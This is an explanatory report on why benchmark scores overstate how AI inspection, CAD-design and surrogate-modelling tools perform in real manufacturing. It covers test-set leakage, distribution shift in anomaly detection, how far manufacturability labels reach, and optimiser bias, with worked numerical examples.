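Scores on BenchCAD have risen quickly. *CADFather* (Savrasov, Elistratov and colleagues, 2026) lists an overlap (IoU) of 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.73 for Claude Opus 5.5, both from pictures alone. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached 0.96 when they had software to render and measure their attempts. The improvement with tools is probably genuine, because a model reproducing a memorised program would have little need to measure anything. The scores alone do not show whether memorisation contributed to the 0.73,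 but testing the same models on newly designed part families would help to answer that.

Researchers have found direct evidence that other test sets have entered training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checks four public base models, which simply continue a text, for leaks from 20 benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the item's complete question and reference answer, and neither was in the input.

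Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with their reference solutions. It even copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some leaked items without help, but it doesn't cover items that a model memorized imperfectly.

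Finished AI agents show signs of leakage too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. In a separate comparison, changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so these drops are weaker evidence of leakage than the mentions of hidden-test rules.

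None of the 20 benchmarks tests engineering design, so these results give no leakage rate for CAD. The continuation test is also hard to apply to commercial models whose developers don't release a base version. An engineering company can avoid having to measure leakage by using only test cases created after the model's training data were collected.

### Tuning against the same test set

A test set can leak through its scores even if nobody sees the cases. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 200 parts, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. A company with a 93% acceptance threshold would probably approve that version, although it is no better than the other 19. Real versions tend to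 share errors, which makes the effect smaller, but a team that keeps adjusting the model based on its scores can make it larger.

Developers should use validation data to choose between versions of a model and run the test only on the version they have chosen, but researchers in visual inspection often choose by test score instead. Once test scores have guided these choices, splitting the old data differently won't undo the leak. The developers need new test cases, preferably from parts made after the last change to the model. The access logs and separation of staff in draft Annex 22 are also meant to keep test data from influencing development.

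Vieira and colleagues reduced leakage without collecting new data. They chose the model's settings using five ways of dividing the Ottawa bearings, then measured its performance using 100 other ways. They acknowledge that some test data may have influenced the settings, so the result could still be slightly too high.

### What private and new test sets cost

Holding out whole objects takes little extra work, but it leaves the model with fewer objects to learn from. In Vieira and colleagues' experiments, models did better when they trained on more bearings, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. The Ottawa data have only five bearings per fault type, so moving one into the test set removes a fifth of the bearings the model could learn that fault from.

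Building a new test set also takes labour. If two engineers each spend 20 minutes on each of 500 drawings, they need 333 hours in total, not counting the time an expert spends settling their disagreements. For physical parts, the company may have to wait for enough real defects to occur.

A model is much less likely to have memorised test answers that are kept private. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes this approach in finance. The dataset's developer kept the questions and answers off the public web until the formal release, which gives "reasonable confidence" that the tested models had not trained on them. As a further check, the study compares models with different training cut-off dates. If models trained after a dataset's release do suddenly better, the answers may have leaked, but newer models are usually better anyway.

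A test set is hard to keep private once testing begins. When a company tests a hosted model, it sends every question to the vendor, who may store it. The company can keep the reference answers on its own computers, forbid the vendor by contract to train on the questions, and reserve some cases for the final test. It also has to check whether anything it has already shared overlaps with the test set. If it gave the vendor last year's drawings to customise the tool, and this year's test drawings are revisions of the same parts, most of the test material has already gone into the model, even though the test set itself is private.

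## How do reference datasets fail to represent production?

A tool can pass a test that has correct reference answers and no leakage and still do badly in the factory, because the parts it inspects there differ from those in the test. Engineers call this difference distribution shift, and it takes several forms. A new lamp changes how a part looks but not whether it is faulty. A better-maintained press makes faults rarer without changing how they look. If a customer lowers the maximum permitted scratch length from 2 mm to 1 mm, some parts that used to be sound now count as faulty, and the reference answers for those same parts are out of date.

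Most of the evidence comes from visual inspection, especially from anomaly detectors, which learn only from pictures of good parts and score each new picture by how unusual it looks. This suits factories, which have plenty of good parts and can't predict every defect. But developers still need defective parts to test the detectors, and those are much harder to get.

### Laboratory defects and missing defect types

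The best-known benchmark for anomaly detectors is MVTec AD, which the software company MVTec released in 2019. It covers 15 kinds of object and surface, including bottles, cables and carpet. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the car-parts maker Valeo and the chip maker Intel, reports that MVTec AD's creators damaged real objects by hand in a laboratory. This quickly produces hundreds of defects, but deliberate scratches are usually easy to see, whereas a worn guide rail in production may leave a mark so faint that it is visible only from one side.

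*ISP-AD*, a dataset from screen printing, includes real defects from the factory floor, many of them small and low in contrast. The paper introducing it argues that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions, so people overestimate how well the tools would do in a factory. However, Baitieva and colleagues point out that hundreds of laboratory defects can be more useful than some production datasets, which contain only a few defective objects photographed from different sides.

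A more serious problem is that most recent datasets have only four or five types of defect, while a real production line may have more than 20. Suppose a line has 20 equally common types and the reference dataset covers five of them. If the tool catches 95% of defects of those five types and 60% of the rest, its sensitivity will be 95% in the test but (5 × 95 + 15 × 60) / 20 ≈ 69% on the line.

Some of the defect types missing from reference datasets are also harder to detect. A crack shows up as something unusual in a picture, but when a clip is missing, the bare surface underneath may look perfectly normal. To catch this, the tool must be able to identify where a clip belongs. A company that assembles parts would learn little about this ability from a dataset of scratches and dents.

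### New lighting, suppliers and sites

Lighting and camera positions change even in factories, which control them more tightly than most places do. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions ageing lamps, stray light, and shifts in camera angle and focus. Inspectors photograph aircraft engine blades through a small hole in the casing, so the view depends on where the hole is.

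The widely used detector PatchCore shows why such changes matter. It divides pictures of good parts into small patches and stores numerical descriptions of a selection of them. For a new picture, it looks up the closest stored match for each patch, and the patch with the worst match determines the part's score. PatchCore may reject a good part photographed under a different lamp because some of its patches are unlike anything in the store. Raising the score threshold for rejection doesn't fully solve this. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, observe that the scores of good and defective patches rise unevenly, so the ranking of parts by score can change too.

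A new supplier can have a similar effect, for instance if its castings are darker or rougher than the old supplier's. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses a dataset that lets developers test for this. It contains 1,857 photographs of engine blades from real inspections, sorted into three production batches. The tool is trained on the first batch and tested on the other two.

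Drawing conventions also vary by supplier. European drawings usually place the view from the left on the right of the sheet, while American drawings place it on the left. An AI drawing reviewer tested only on a company's own American drawings could flag a correctly placed hole in a European supplier's drawing as being on the wrong side.

In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari describes a tool for rating factory incidents at a company he advised. The tool was trained on data from a sterile site, and it under-rated risks at a new site that did packaging. Nobody noticed at first, and the quality team approved every rating, because each one looked reasonable on its own. The problem emerged only when a periodic review compared a few months of ratings across the sites.

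This is one adviser's account, and it doesn't include the number of incidents the tool under-rated. But approvers could plausibly miss the pattern, because a single "medium" rating gives them no reason to suspect that the site never gets a "high" one.

### Awkward cases left out

*Kaputt* (2025) presents a dataset of 238,421 pictures of 48,376 retail items from Amazon's logistics operations, some of them crushed, torn or leaking. The researchers removed low-quality pictures, pictures in which the item was missing or off-centre, and items for which they had no undamaged example. These are reasonable choices for a research dataset, but a warehouse inspection system has to check items wherever they land in the tray.

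Leaving out a few unclear cases can hide a large share of the errors. Suppose 5% of a factory's pictures are blurred or off-centre, and a tool is right on 98% of the clear pictures and 70% of the unclear ones. If the testers leave out the unclear pictures, they will measure an error rate of 2%. The true rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, so the tool will make 70% more mistakes than they expect.

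Many developers also crop the edges of every picture before testing. Baitieva and colleagues note that this can raise the score by removing false alarms, but on a real line the detector would miss defects near the edge. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports that the published code for INP-Former, a recent anomaly detector, resizes each picture to 448 × 448 pixels and keeps the central 392 × 392, discarding 1 − (392 / 448)² = 23% of the picture. That does little harm if every object sits in the middle of the frame, as most do in MVTec AD.

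### A different share of faulty cases

Developers need many faulty cases to measure sensitivity, so reference datasets usually contain a much larger share of them than production does. In MVTec AD's test set, 1,258 of the 1,725 pictures (73%) show a defect. Kaputt has a share of 28.6%, chosen in line with other benchmarks.

The hypothetical drawing reviewer's precision fell from 63% in the test to 13% when only one drawing in a hundred was faulty. If one in fifty is faulty, a set of 10,000 drawings has 200 faulty ones and 9,800 sound ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the reviewer flags 0.92 × 200 = 184 of the faulty drawings and 0.06 × 9,800 = 588 of the sound ones, so its precision is 184 / (184 + 588) = 24%, still far below the 63% in the test.

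| Share of drawings that are faulty | Faulty drawings flagged per 10,000 | Sound drawings flagged per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the test) | 920 | 540 | 63% |
| 2% | 184 | 588 | 24% |
| 1% | 92 | 594 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 599 | 1.5% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the drawings are sound in every case, while the number of true flags falls in proportion to the share of faulty drawings. To keep its precision at 63% when 2% of drawings are faulty, the reviewer could wrongly flag only 108 of the 9,800 sound ones, which means its specificity would have to rise from 94% to 98.9%.

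Accuracy doesn't reflect this problem. When 2% of drawings are faulty, accuracy is (184 + 9,212) / 10,000 = 94.0%, slightly higher than in the test. AUROC stays the same because it is calculated from pairs of one faulty and one sound case, so the proportion of faulty cases doesn't affect it.

The best model trained on Kaputt's labelled pictures found 59.4% of the damaged items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the undamaged ones. With 28.6% of items damaged, about 96% of the flagged items would be damaged. If only 1% of the items in a warehouse were damaged, about 37% of the flagged items would be.

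On fast production lines, even a low false-alarm rate can be too high. *A Novel Inspection System For Variable Data Printing Using Deep Learning* (2020) warns that a rate of 0.1% on a high-speed press could annoy operators enough that they ignore the inspection system or switch it off. The paper gives no measurements to support this. At 100,000 prints a day, a 0.1% rate would mean about 100 false alarms.

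This is the easiest kind of shift to correct for, since a company that knows its real fault rate can do the calculation before it buys the tool. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. If designers already catch the obvious faults, the ones that reach the drawing reviewer will be harder to find than those in the test.

### The Valeo and Intel comparison

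Baitieva and colleagues ran eight anomaly detectors on public datasets and measured how much inspection work each would save. They set each detector's threshold so that it missed 2% of defective parts, which is the car industry's limit for an acceptable human inspector, and calculated the share of good parts it passed. They call this share PG2, and it is the detector's specificity at 98% sensitivity.

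One of the production datasets, VAD, has 5,000 pictures of a single kind of product with more than 20 types of defect. PatchCore's AUROC on it was 88.0%, the highest of the eight, but its PG2 was only 16.5%. If a factory used PatchCore to pass parts automatically, inspectors would still have to check more than 83 of every 100 good parts.

The two figures differ so much because PG2 depends on the defective parts that look most normal. PG2 allows the tool to miss only two out of 100 defective parts, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch the third most normal-looking one. If that part looks more normal than most good parts, the tool will reject most good parts too. AUROC averages over all pairs of good and defective parts, so a few difficult defects barely affect it.

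The last two columns of the table show the results on VAD after the researchers altered the test pictures to imitate changes in a factory.

| Detector | AUROC | Good parts passed (PG2) | AUROC, altered pictures | PG2, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% | 69.4% | 13.0% |
| MMR | 87.6% | 27.6% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| RD4AD | 84.7% | 20.1% | 51.7% | 2.0% |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
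| CSFlow | 82.2% | 17.1% | 52.4% | 2.0% |
| GLASS | 79.2% | 10.3% | 58.1% | 5.1% |
| SimpleNet | 69.7% | 5.3% | 57.1% | 4.1% |
| DRAEM | 57.7% | 1.8% | 51.2% | 3.1% |

A company that chose by AUROC would pick PatchCore, but MMR would pass two-thirds more good parts at the same miss rate. Choosing by the score on MVTec AD would be worse, because GLASS has one of the highest published scores there, above 99.9%, but did worse on VAD than several older detectors.

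Production pictures aren't always harder than laboratory ones, so the label "real-world" is a poor guide to how demanding a test is. In the main comparison, PatchCore's AUROC averaged 91.6% on the five production datasets and 88.6% on the three laboratory ones. The researchers had deliberately picked harder categories from one of the laboratory datasets, and another includes missing and misplaced components.

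All the images were also shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, which can make small defects disappear. At 512 × 512, PatchCore's average PG2 over three datasets rose from 40.9% to 60.0%, but its PG2 on VAD was only 21.0%.

To imitate distribution shift, Baitieva and colleagues altered each test picture in one or two ways, such as adding blur, noise or shadows, changing the colours, or slightly changing the angle or framing. They did not alter the training pictures. Over the same three datasets, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and RD4AD's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than random scoring. Both tests used the same parts, so harder parts can't explain the fall. But some alterations may have made the defects themselves harder to see, since a shadow can cover a scratch and a tighter frame can cut it off.

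A benchmark with carefully checked training pictures doesn't reveal how much worse a model performs when some of the supposedly good pictures show defects. This is likely in a factory, given how often inspectors miss defects. When the researchers replaced 16% of the good training pictures with defective ones, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 89.2% to 84.7%, and its PG2 fell from 37.0% to 26.8%. SimpleNet's AUROC fell further, from 80.4% to 68.8%.

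Puzzlingly, PatchCore caught more defects in this experiment when 4% of its training pictures were defective. When it was allowed to reject only 2% of good parts, the share of defects it caught rose from 56.9% to 87.1%. Baitieva and colleagues say this needs more research. They took the defective pictures from the test set, which may have changed the test.

### Separating shift from difficulty

The most quoted evidence of shift compares scores on different datasets. PatchCore's AUROC is 99.1% on MVTec AD but 71.0% on AeBAD, a dataset of aero-engine blades. INP-Former's is 99.7% on MVTec AD but, with its default settings, 63.4% on the newer MVTec AD 2. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, point out that such gaps combine the effect of shift with differences in objects, defects, images and difficulty. Isolating the effect of shift requires comparing results within a single dataset.

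*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces AeBAD, a dataset of photographs of blades from real engines and full-size replicas. The main part of the dataset has 521 training pictures, all of blades without defects, and four test sets. One test set has the same conditions as the training pictures, and the other three have new backgrounds, new lighting or new camera positions.

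| Detector | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New camera positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Reverse distillation (RD4AD) | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |

PatchCore's 71.0% is the average of its four scores. Its AUROC was only 75.2% even under familiar conditions, so the changes in the test did not cause 24 of the 28 points between its scores on MVTec AD and AeBAD. Blades are harder even without those changes, partly because they appear at different sizes and angles. New camera positions lowered PatchCore's score by another 15 points, while new backgrounds and lighting made almost no difference.

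The four test sets contain different pictures and may not be equally difficult. Four of the seven detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, including their own MMR, scored higher under the new lighting than under the old, and the unfamiliar lighting is unlikely to have helped them.

MVTec AD 2 provides a cleaner comparison because it shows the same scenes under different lighting. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* because the best detectors' scores on older benchmarks often differed by less than a percentage point. It has more than 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of product. *SuperAD* (2025) lists the lighting conditions as regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources. Two test sets have secret answers, one with regular lighting and the other with the same scenes under a random mixture of conditions.

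A 2025 contest scored tools on two sets of images, one in regular lighting and one in mixed lighting. It used the F1 score calculated over pixels, so a tool had to outline the defect as well as notice it. Entrants also had to choose their own operating threshold, as a factory would. MSFlow, one of the contest's baseline detectors, scored 21.8% under regular lighting and 9.0% under mixed lighting. Another baseline, EfficientAD, fell from 15.4% to 8.0%. The mixed set includes some images in regular lighting, so the loss under unfamiliar lighting alone is probably larger.

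The winning entry, ISVL, fell only from 53.8% to 51.4%. Several of the leading teams had trained their tools on artificially altered copies of the good pictures to prepare the tools for new conditions. The top three entries all built on INP-Former, the detector that did badly on MVTec AD 2 with its default settings. Liang and Osorio Rivera found that at least one of those settings worked well on two older benchmarks but was a poor choice for the new one. A factory could therefore reject a good method because its default settings don't suit the factory's own pictures.

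The low scores on the Kaputt dataset seem to be mostly due to its difficulty. Without training on Kaputt, no detector or general vision-language model the researchers tested exceeded an AUROC of 57.0%, and PatchCore scored 54.7%. PatchCore had at most three reference pictures of each item, often in a different position, whereas on MVTec AD it has dozens or hundreds of aligned ones. The best model trained on Kaputt's labelled pictures reached 94.3% on items that weren't in its training data. All the pictures came from enclosed stations with constant lighting, so this score doesn't show how well the model would work under different lighting.

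A manufacturer needs to know how production differs from the benchmark, because the remedy depends on the difference. If the lighting has changed, it can restore the old lamp or add training pictures taken under the new one. If the parts are harder to judge than those in the benchmark, it needs a better tool.

### The best current scores

The highest scores that Han and colleagues report for changed conditions come from adjusting a detector to each new lot. An inspector picks eight definitely good parts from the lot, and the software compares pictures of them. It treats any differences among the eight as harmless and ignores differences of that kind when it scores the rest of the lot.

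With this adjustment, a detector called SubspaceAD improved from 70.9% to 85.8% AUROC on MVTec AD 2 and from 73.6% to 88.1% on AeBAD. PatchCore improved from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2 but gained only about two points on AeBAD. On two datasets without deliberate shift, the effects were small and mixed. The method can also do harm, because defects may resemble the variation it removes.

These scores are much better than before, but still far below the 99% that detectors reach on MVTec AD. They are also close to PatchCore's AUROC on VAD, where five-sixths of the good parts would still have needed a human inspector. VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026) uses MVTec AD 2 and an extended version of Kaputt, so researchers evidently still regard both as hard.

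The scores for adjusted detectors may be slightly too high. MVTec AD 2 shows each scene under several kinds of lighting, so one of the eight pictures could show the same objects as a picture used for scoring. When Han and colleagues removed all such pictures from the test, the gains in AUROC were smaller, though still positive for most detectors.

A factory that adjusts its detector to every lot no longer uses exactly the tool it tested, so its acceptance test would have to include the adjustment and the possibility that an inspector picks a defective part for it by mistake. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the adjustment still improved the average AUROC with up to three defective parts among the eight, but the detectors became worse at locating defects with fewer than three.

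## Can designs that match a reference be manufactured?

In less than a week, two members of OpenAI's hardware team used GPT-6 Astra to design a small device for talking to Codex, the company's coding agent. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), Astra worked out what the device should do, shaped the enclosure, chose the electronic components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the software. OpenAI wanted to see whether a model could do all this without anyone editing the design directly. A contract manufacturer then built a small batch of prototypes in under a month.

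The design still needed several rounds of review and changes before a factory could produce it in quantity. Astra had not always allowed for the manufacturer's capabilities, the tolerances, or the details people need to assemble the device. The report doesn't list the faults, so it's hard to know whether they were small, such as a missing chamfer, or would have meant redesigning the enclosure.

In the same announcement, OpenAI gave scores on BenchCAD 2.0. Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting, and a newer internal model averaged 0.875. The newer model's designs may also need fewer rounds of review, but that is mostly not what BenchCAD measures.

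### What BenchCAD measures

The first version of BenchCAD has four tasks: writing a program that builds a part shown in four pictures, editing an existing program, answering questions about a part from pictures, and answering the same questions from the part's code. The editing score is the share of the needed change that the model achieves. If the original part has an overlap (IoU) of 0.90 with the target and the edited part has 0.96, the score is (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.6.

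These scores allow errors that would matter in a factory. An answer about a ratio counts as correct if it is within 5%, and the overlap score ignores differences in orientation and overall scale. Zhang and colleagues kept a reference part only if its program ran within 30 seconds, the program produced a proper solid, and an expert approved the part's picture. These steps don't establish how to make the part.

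Many of the references can probably be manufactured. In 52 of the 106 families, the dimensions come from published standards, such as DIN 338 for twist drills, and factories already make parts like these. A model that copies such a part exactly will produce a shape that can be made. But for a new design, such as OpenAI's device, there is no existing part to show that it can be made. Even an exact copy specifies only the nominal shape, not the grade of steel, the hardness or the tolerances.

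Models also tend to simplify how a shape is built. Zhang and colleagues found that models often replaced sweeps and twists with plain extrusions, which push a flat outline straight out into a solid. A spring modelled as a stack of separate rings would look much like a real one from the side, but a manufacturer couldn't make it by winding wire.

Overlap is also a poor measure of surface type. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore also scores whether a reconstructed part's surfaces are of the same types as the original's, such as planes or cylinders. Its agent rebuilds parts from meshes, which describe a surface as many small facets. A language model chooses the operations, and measuring software supplies the dimensions. On two collections of mechanical parts, the agent scored 0.818 and 0.909 for surface type, compared with 0.705 and 0.800 for CADFather using the same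 language model. Surface type matters in a workshop because machining software can recognise a cylindrical hole and select a drill for it, but may not recognise a hole made of narrow flat strips.

Stevenson (2026) reported in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that the best scores on the first version were approaching the maximum by September 2026. BenchCAD's published plan for version 2.0 extended the benchmark to 150 part families and let models use tools, see the results of running their programs, and revise their work over several turns. In its announcement, OpenAI describes BenchCAD as a test of rebuilding parts and assemblies and identifying the connections on circuit boards.

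*BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a later version of the benchmark, 2.1, which has a core set of 100 cases and six tasks, including rebuilding parts from engineering drawings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 in the benchmark's standard set-up and 0.835 with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running the model with tools. According to BenchCAD, scores from different set-ups should not be compared, nor should scores on 2.1 be compared with scores on 2.0. These figures therefore don't show whether Fable 5.2 is better or worse than the OpenAI model that scored 0.875.

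Progress on real devices has also been fast. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and that the prototypes worked without fixes to their circuits. About a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested could not reliably lay out a circuit board. A working prototype is better evidence than a benchmark score because the circuit has to function. These results are still limited to prototypes, with enclosures that Claude designed for 3D printing.

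### Why one label per part is incomplete

A 3D printer can make an enclosure with vertical walls, but an injection-moulded enclosure usually needs slightly tapered walls so that it slides out of the mould. The same CAD file can be fine for ten printed prototypes and wrong for 50,000 moulded units. If a reference dataset labels the enclosure "manufacturable" without specifying a process, a tool that flags the vertical walls will be marked wrong, even when its user plans to mould the part.

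When a shape can be either moulded or printed, the cheaper process depends on the number of units. Suppose a mould costs €20,000 and each moulded part costs €1, while each printed part costs €15. Moulding becomes cheaper above 20,000 / (15 − 1) ≈ 1,430 parts. A design that can only be printed might therefore be acceptable for an order of 500 but far too expensive for an order of 50,000.

Machines and suppliers also differ within a single process. When a press bends a sheet into a narrow channel with tall sides, the first side may hit a straight punch during the second bend. A gooseneck punch has a recess that leaves room for that side. A supplier with only straight punches can therefore be right to reject a channel that a supplier with a gooseneck punch can make without trouble.

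*BenDFM* sorts manufacturability labels by whether they depend on the manufacturing set-up, and by whether they describe feasibility (can the design be made?) or complexity (how hard is it to make?).

| | Feasibility | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the shape | A milled part has a sealed cavity that no cutter can reach | Ratio of a hole's depth to its diameter |
| Depends on the set-up | The punch hits the part during bending | Machining time, cost or number of tool changes |

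A company can reuse labels in the top row across workshops that use the same process. Labels in the bottom row are often more useful in practice, but they apply only to particular machines, tools and sequences of operations. It is easy to move from one row to the other without noticing. For example, a hole's depth-to-diameter ratio describes its shape, but CADEngBench's rule of rejecting every ratio above eight assumes ordinary drills. A workshop with a gun drill, which is made for deep holes, could routinely exceed that limit.

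Company archives are a poor source of feasibility labels because companies rarely keep designs that nobody could make. A reference dataset built from released drawings may contain almost no infeasible parts. It can be used to measure how often a checker wrongly rejects feasible designs, but not to get a useful estimate of the share of infeasible designs it catches. A model trained on the same archive may also overestimate the feasibility of a rough first draft, since the archived designs have been through several rounds of improvement.

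### Twenty thousand simulated parts

The dataset in *BenDFM* supplies the missing failures by including computer-generated parts that fail. Software starts with a flat sheet and adds bent flanges one at a time, choosing their angles, radii and shapes partly at random. It then models a punch and a die, the tools above and below the sheet, around each bend. It moves the flange in steps of 5° from flat to its final angle and checks whether either tool overlaps the part. Because an operator can slide a part along the tools, the software tries positions at the left, centre and right of the bend before it records a collision.

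The software also produces the flat pattern that a factory would cut before bending. Metal stretches on the outside of a bend and compresses on the inside, so the pattern needs an allowance for each bend:

BA = (π / 180) × θ × (r + K × t)

Here θ is the bend angle in degrees, r is the inside radius, t is the sheet thickness, and K is a factor that depends on the material, usually between 0.3 and 0.5. For a 90° bend with a radius of 2 mm in a sheet 1.5 mm thick, the allowance is 1.571 × (2 + 0.3 × 1.5) = 3.85 mm if K is 0.3, and 1.571 × (2 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 4.32 mm if K is 0.5. The difference is 0.47 mm per bend, or nearly 1.9 mm over four bends. If a factory cuts the pattern with the wrong K, the holes may not line up, even though the CAD model matches the reference exactly.

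The more accurate of the two kinds of neural network tested on the dataset represented each part as a graph of its surfaces and the connections between them. The labels that depend on the set-up were probably harder to predict because a collision halfway through a bend can leave no obvious sign in the finished shape.

This dataset's main advantage is that every collision label has a known cause, but its main limitation is that the simulated tools may not resemble a buyer's. A collision check also doesn't cover other reasons to scrap a bent part, such as cracking at a tight radius. A manufacturer could use these parts to compare checkers, but would want to regenerate the collision labels with its own punches and dies before setting an acceptance threshold.

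### Assemblies

Some of the faults in OpenAI's device were in assembly details, which a benchmark of single parts cannot test. *IndustrialCAD-1400* (2026) tests whether models can design whole pieces of equipment from written requests. It has 400 requests for different types of equipment, from filters to coating lines, and another 1,000 that are more detailed and come in groups of four. Within each group, the dimensions change but the components and materials stay the same, so a model has to adjust the design without losing anything.

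One request in the benchmark is for a pump skid, a frame that holds a pump and its connected equipment. The frame must measure 3,900 × 1,600 mm, with pipes 170 mm in diameter, a motor 900 mm long and 810 mm of clearance for servicing. The request also lists 11 other kinds of component, including valves, a gauge, a drip tray, lifting lugs and a heat exchanger. Many layouts could meet these requirements, so the benchmark doesn't score designs on their similarity to a reference.

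GPT-6 Astra scores each design from 0 to 100, based on the request and three pictures of its exterior. Programs that fail to produce a usable design score zero. Of the four models compared, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average, at 67.6, and MiniMax-M3 had the lowest, at 53.0. All four ran with reasoning switched off and could correct a failed program only once, so current tools would probably do better in normal use.

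Failed programs account for much of the difference between models on some equipment. On pressure vessels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 74.1 and MiniMax-M3 averaged 33.9. But MiniMax-M3 produced a usable design for 57.5% of those requests, and those designs averaged 33.9 / 0.575 = 59. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced one for 95%, with an average of 78. A buyer whose software retries failed programs would care more about the averages for usable designs.

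The benchmark adds a useful test of whether a design has all its components in a sensible arrangement, but its pictures are too coarse for most questions of fit. Each picture is 1,024 pixels wide, so in a front view of the pump skid one pixel covers at least 3,900 mm / 1,024 = 3.8 mm. The judge couldn't see a 1 mm misalignment between the pump and motor shafts, yet many couplings allow far less misalignment than that. The pictures also can't show whether a fitter could reach the bolts, or whether one component blocks the installation of another. The benchmark includes some geometric measurements, but they don't count towards the main score.

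### Surrogate models and unfamiliar shapes

Some AI tools recommend a shape because they predict that it will perform well. The prediction often comes from a surrogate model, which is trained on thousands of simulated designs to estimate a result such as drag or stress. A full simulation of the air around a car can take hours on a large computer, but a surrogate can estimate the drag in seconds, so engineers can compare thousands of shapes instead of a few dozen.

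The surrogate's accuracy depends heavily on how closely a new shape resembles the training shapes. If developers train and test it on randomly split variants of one saloon car, a low test error is weak evidence that it will be accurate on a van.

Aerodynamics makes this worse because a small change in shape can alter the whole flow. On a simplified car body that researchers often use in wind tunnels, drag increases as the rear slope steepens to about 30° and then drops abruptly, because the air stops following the slope. A surrogate trained only on slopes of up to 25° has no example of the drop, so it will probably predict that drag keeps increasing.

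As with families of parts, developers should hold out a whole body type, such as vans, and report the error on it separately from the error on new saloons. They should also check whether the surrogate ranks designs correctly, because a smaller error doesn't guarantee a better ranking. A surrogate that overestimates the drag of every van by 5% will still pick the best van, but one with errors of 2% in random directions can't reliably rank the best designs if their drag differs by only 1%.

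### Why an optimiser finds the surrogate's mistakes

An optimiser is software that searches for the design with the best predicted result. It ranks both good designs and those that the surrogate wrongly rates as good at the top of its list, with no way to tell them apart. Designs that the surrogate wrongly rates as bad go to the bottom, so nobody checks them.

Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 car shapes whose true drag coefficients have an average of 0.250 and a standard deviation of 0.003. The surrogate's errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.004. If the true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the predictions have a standard deviation of √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. The lowest of the 1,000 predictions will then be about 3.24 standard deviations below the average, at 0.250 − 3.24 × 0.005 = 0.234.

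On average, only 0.003² / 0.005² = 36% of that improvement is real, so the chosen shape's true drag coefficient is likely to be about 0.250 − 0.36 × 0.016 = 0.244. That is still better than a typical shape, so the search was worthwhile. But the prediction for this shape is wrong by about 4%, whereas a reference dataset of random shapes would have shown only the surrogate's typical error of 0.004 / 0.250 = 1.6%.

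The error can be much larger outside the training data, and the optimiser's objective often favours designs there. For example, suppose a flat bracket deflects by 64 / t³ mm under load, where t is its thickness in millimetres. A simple surrogate trained on brackets between 4 and 5 mm thick fits a straight line through the two ends of that range, 1.00 mm of deflection at 4 mm and 0.512 mm at 5 mm. Within the range, its predictions are at most 8% too high and never too low, so any error is on the safe side.

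An engineer now asks for the lightest bracket that deflects no more than 1.5 mm. Thinner brackets are lighter, so the optimiser follows the line towards thinner brackets and recommends 3.0 mm, with a predicted deflection of 1.00 + 0.488 = 1.49 mm. The true deflection is 64 / 27 = 2.37 mm, which is 58% over the limit. Real surrogates are far more flexible than a straight line, but they also have no data at 3 mm.

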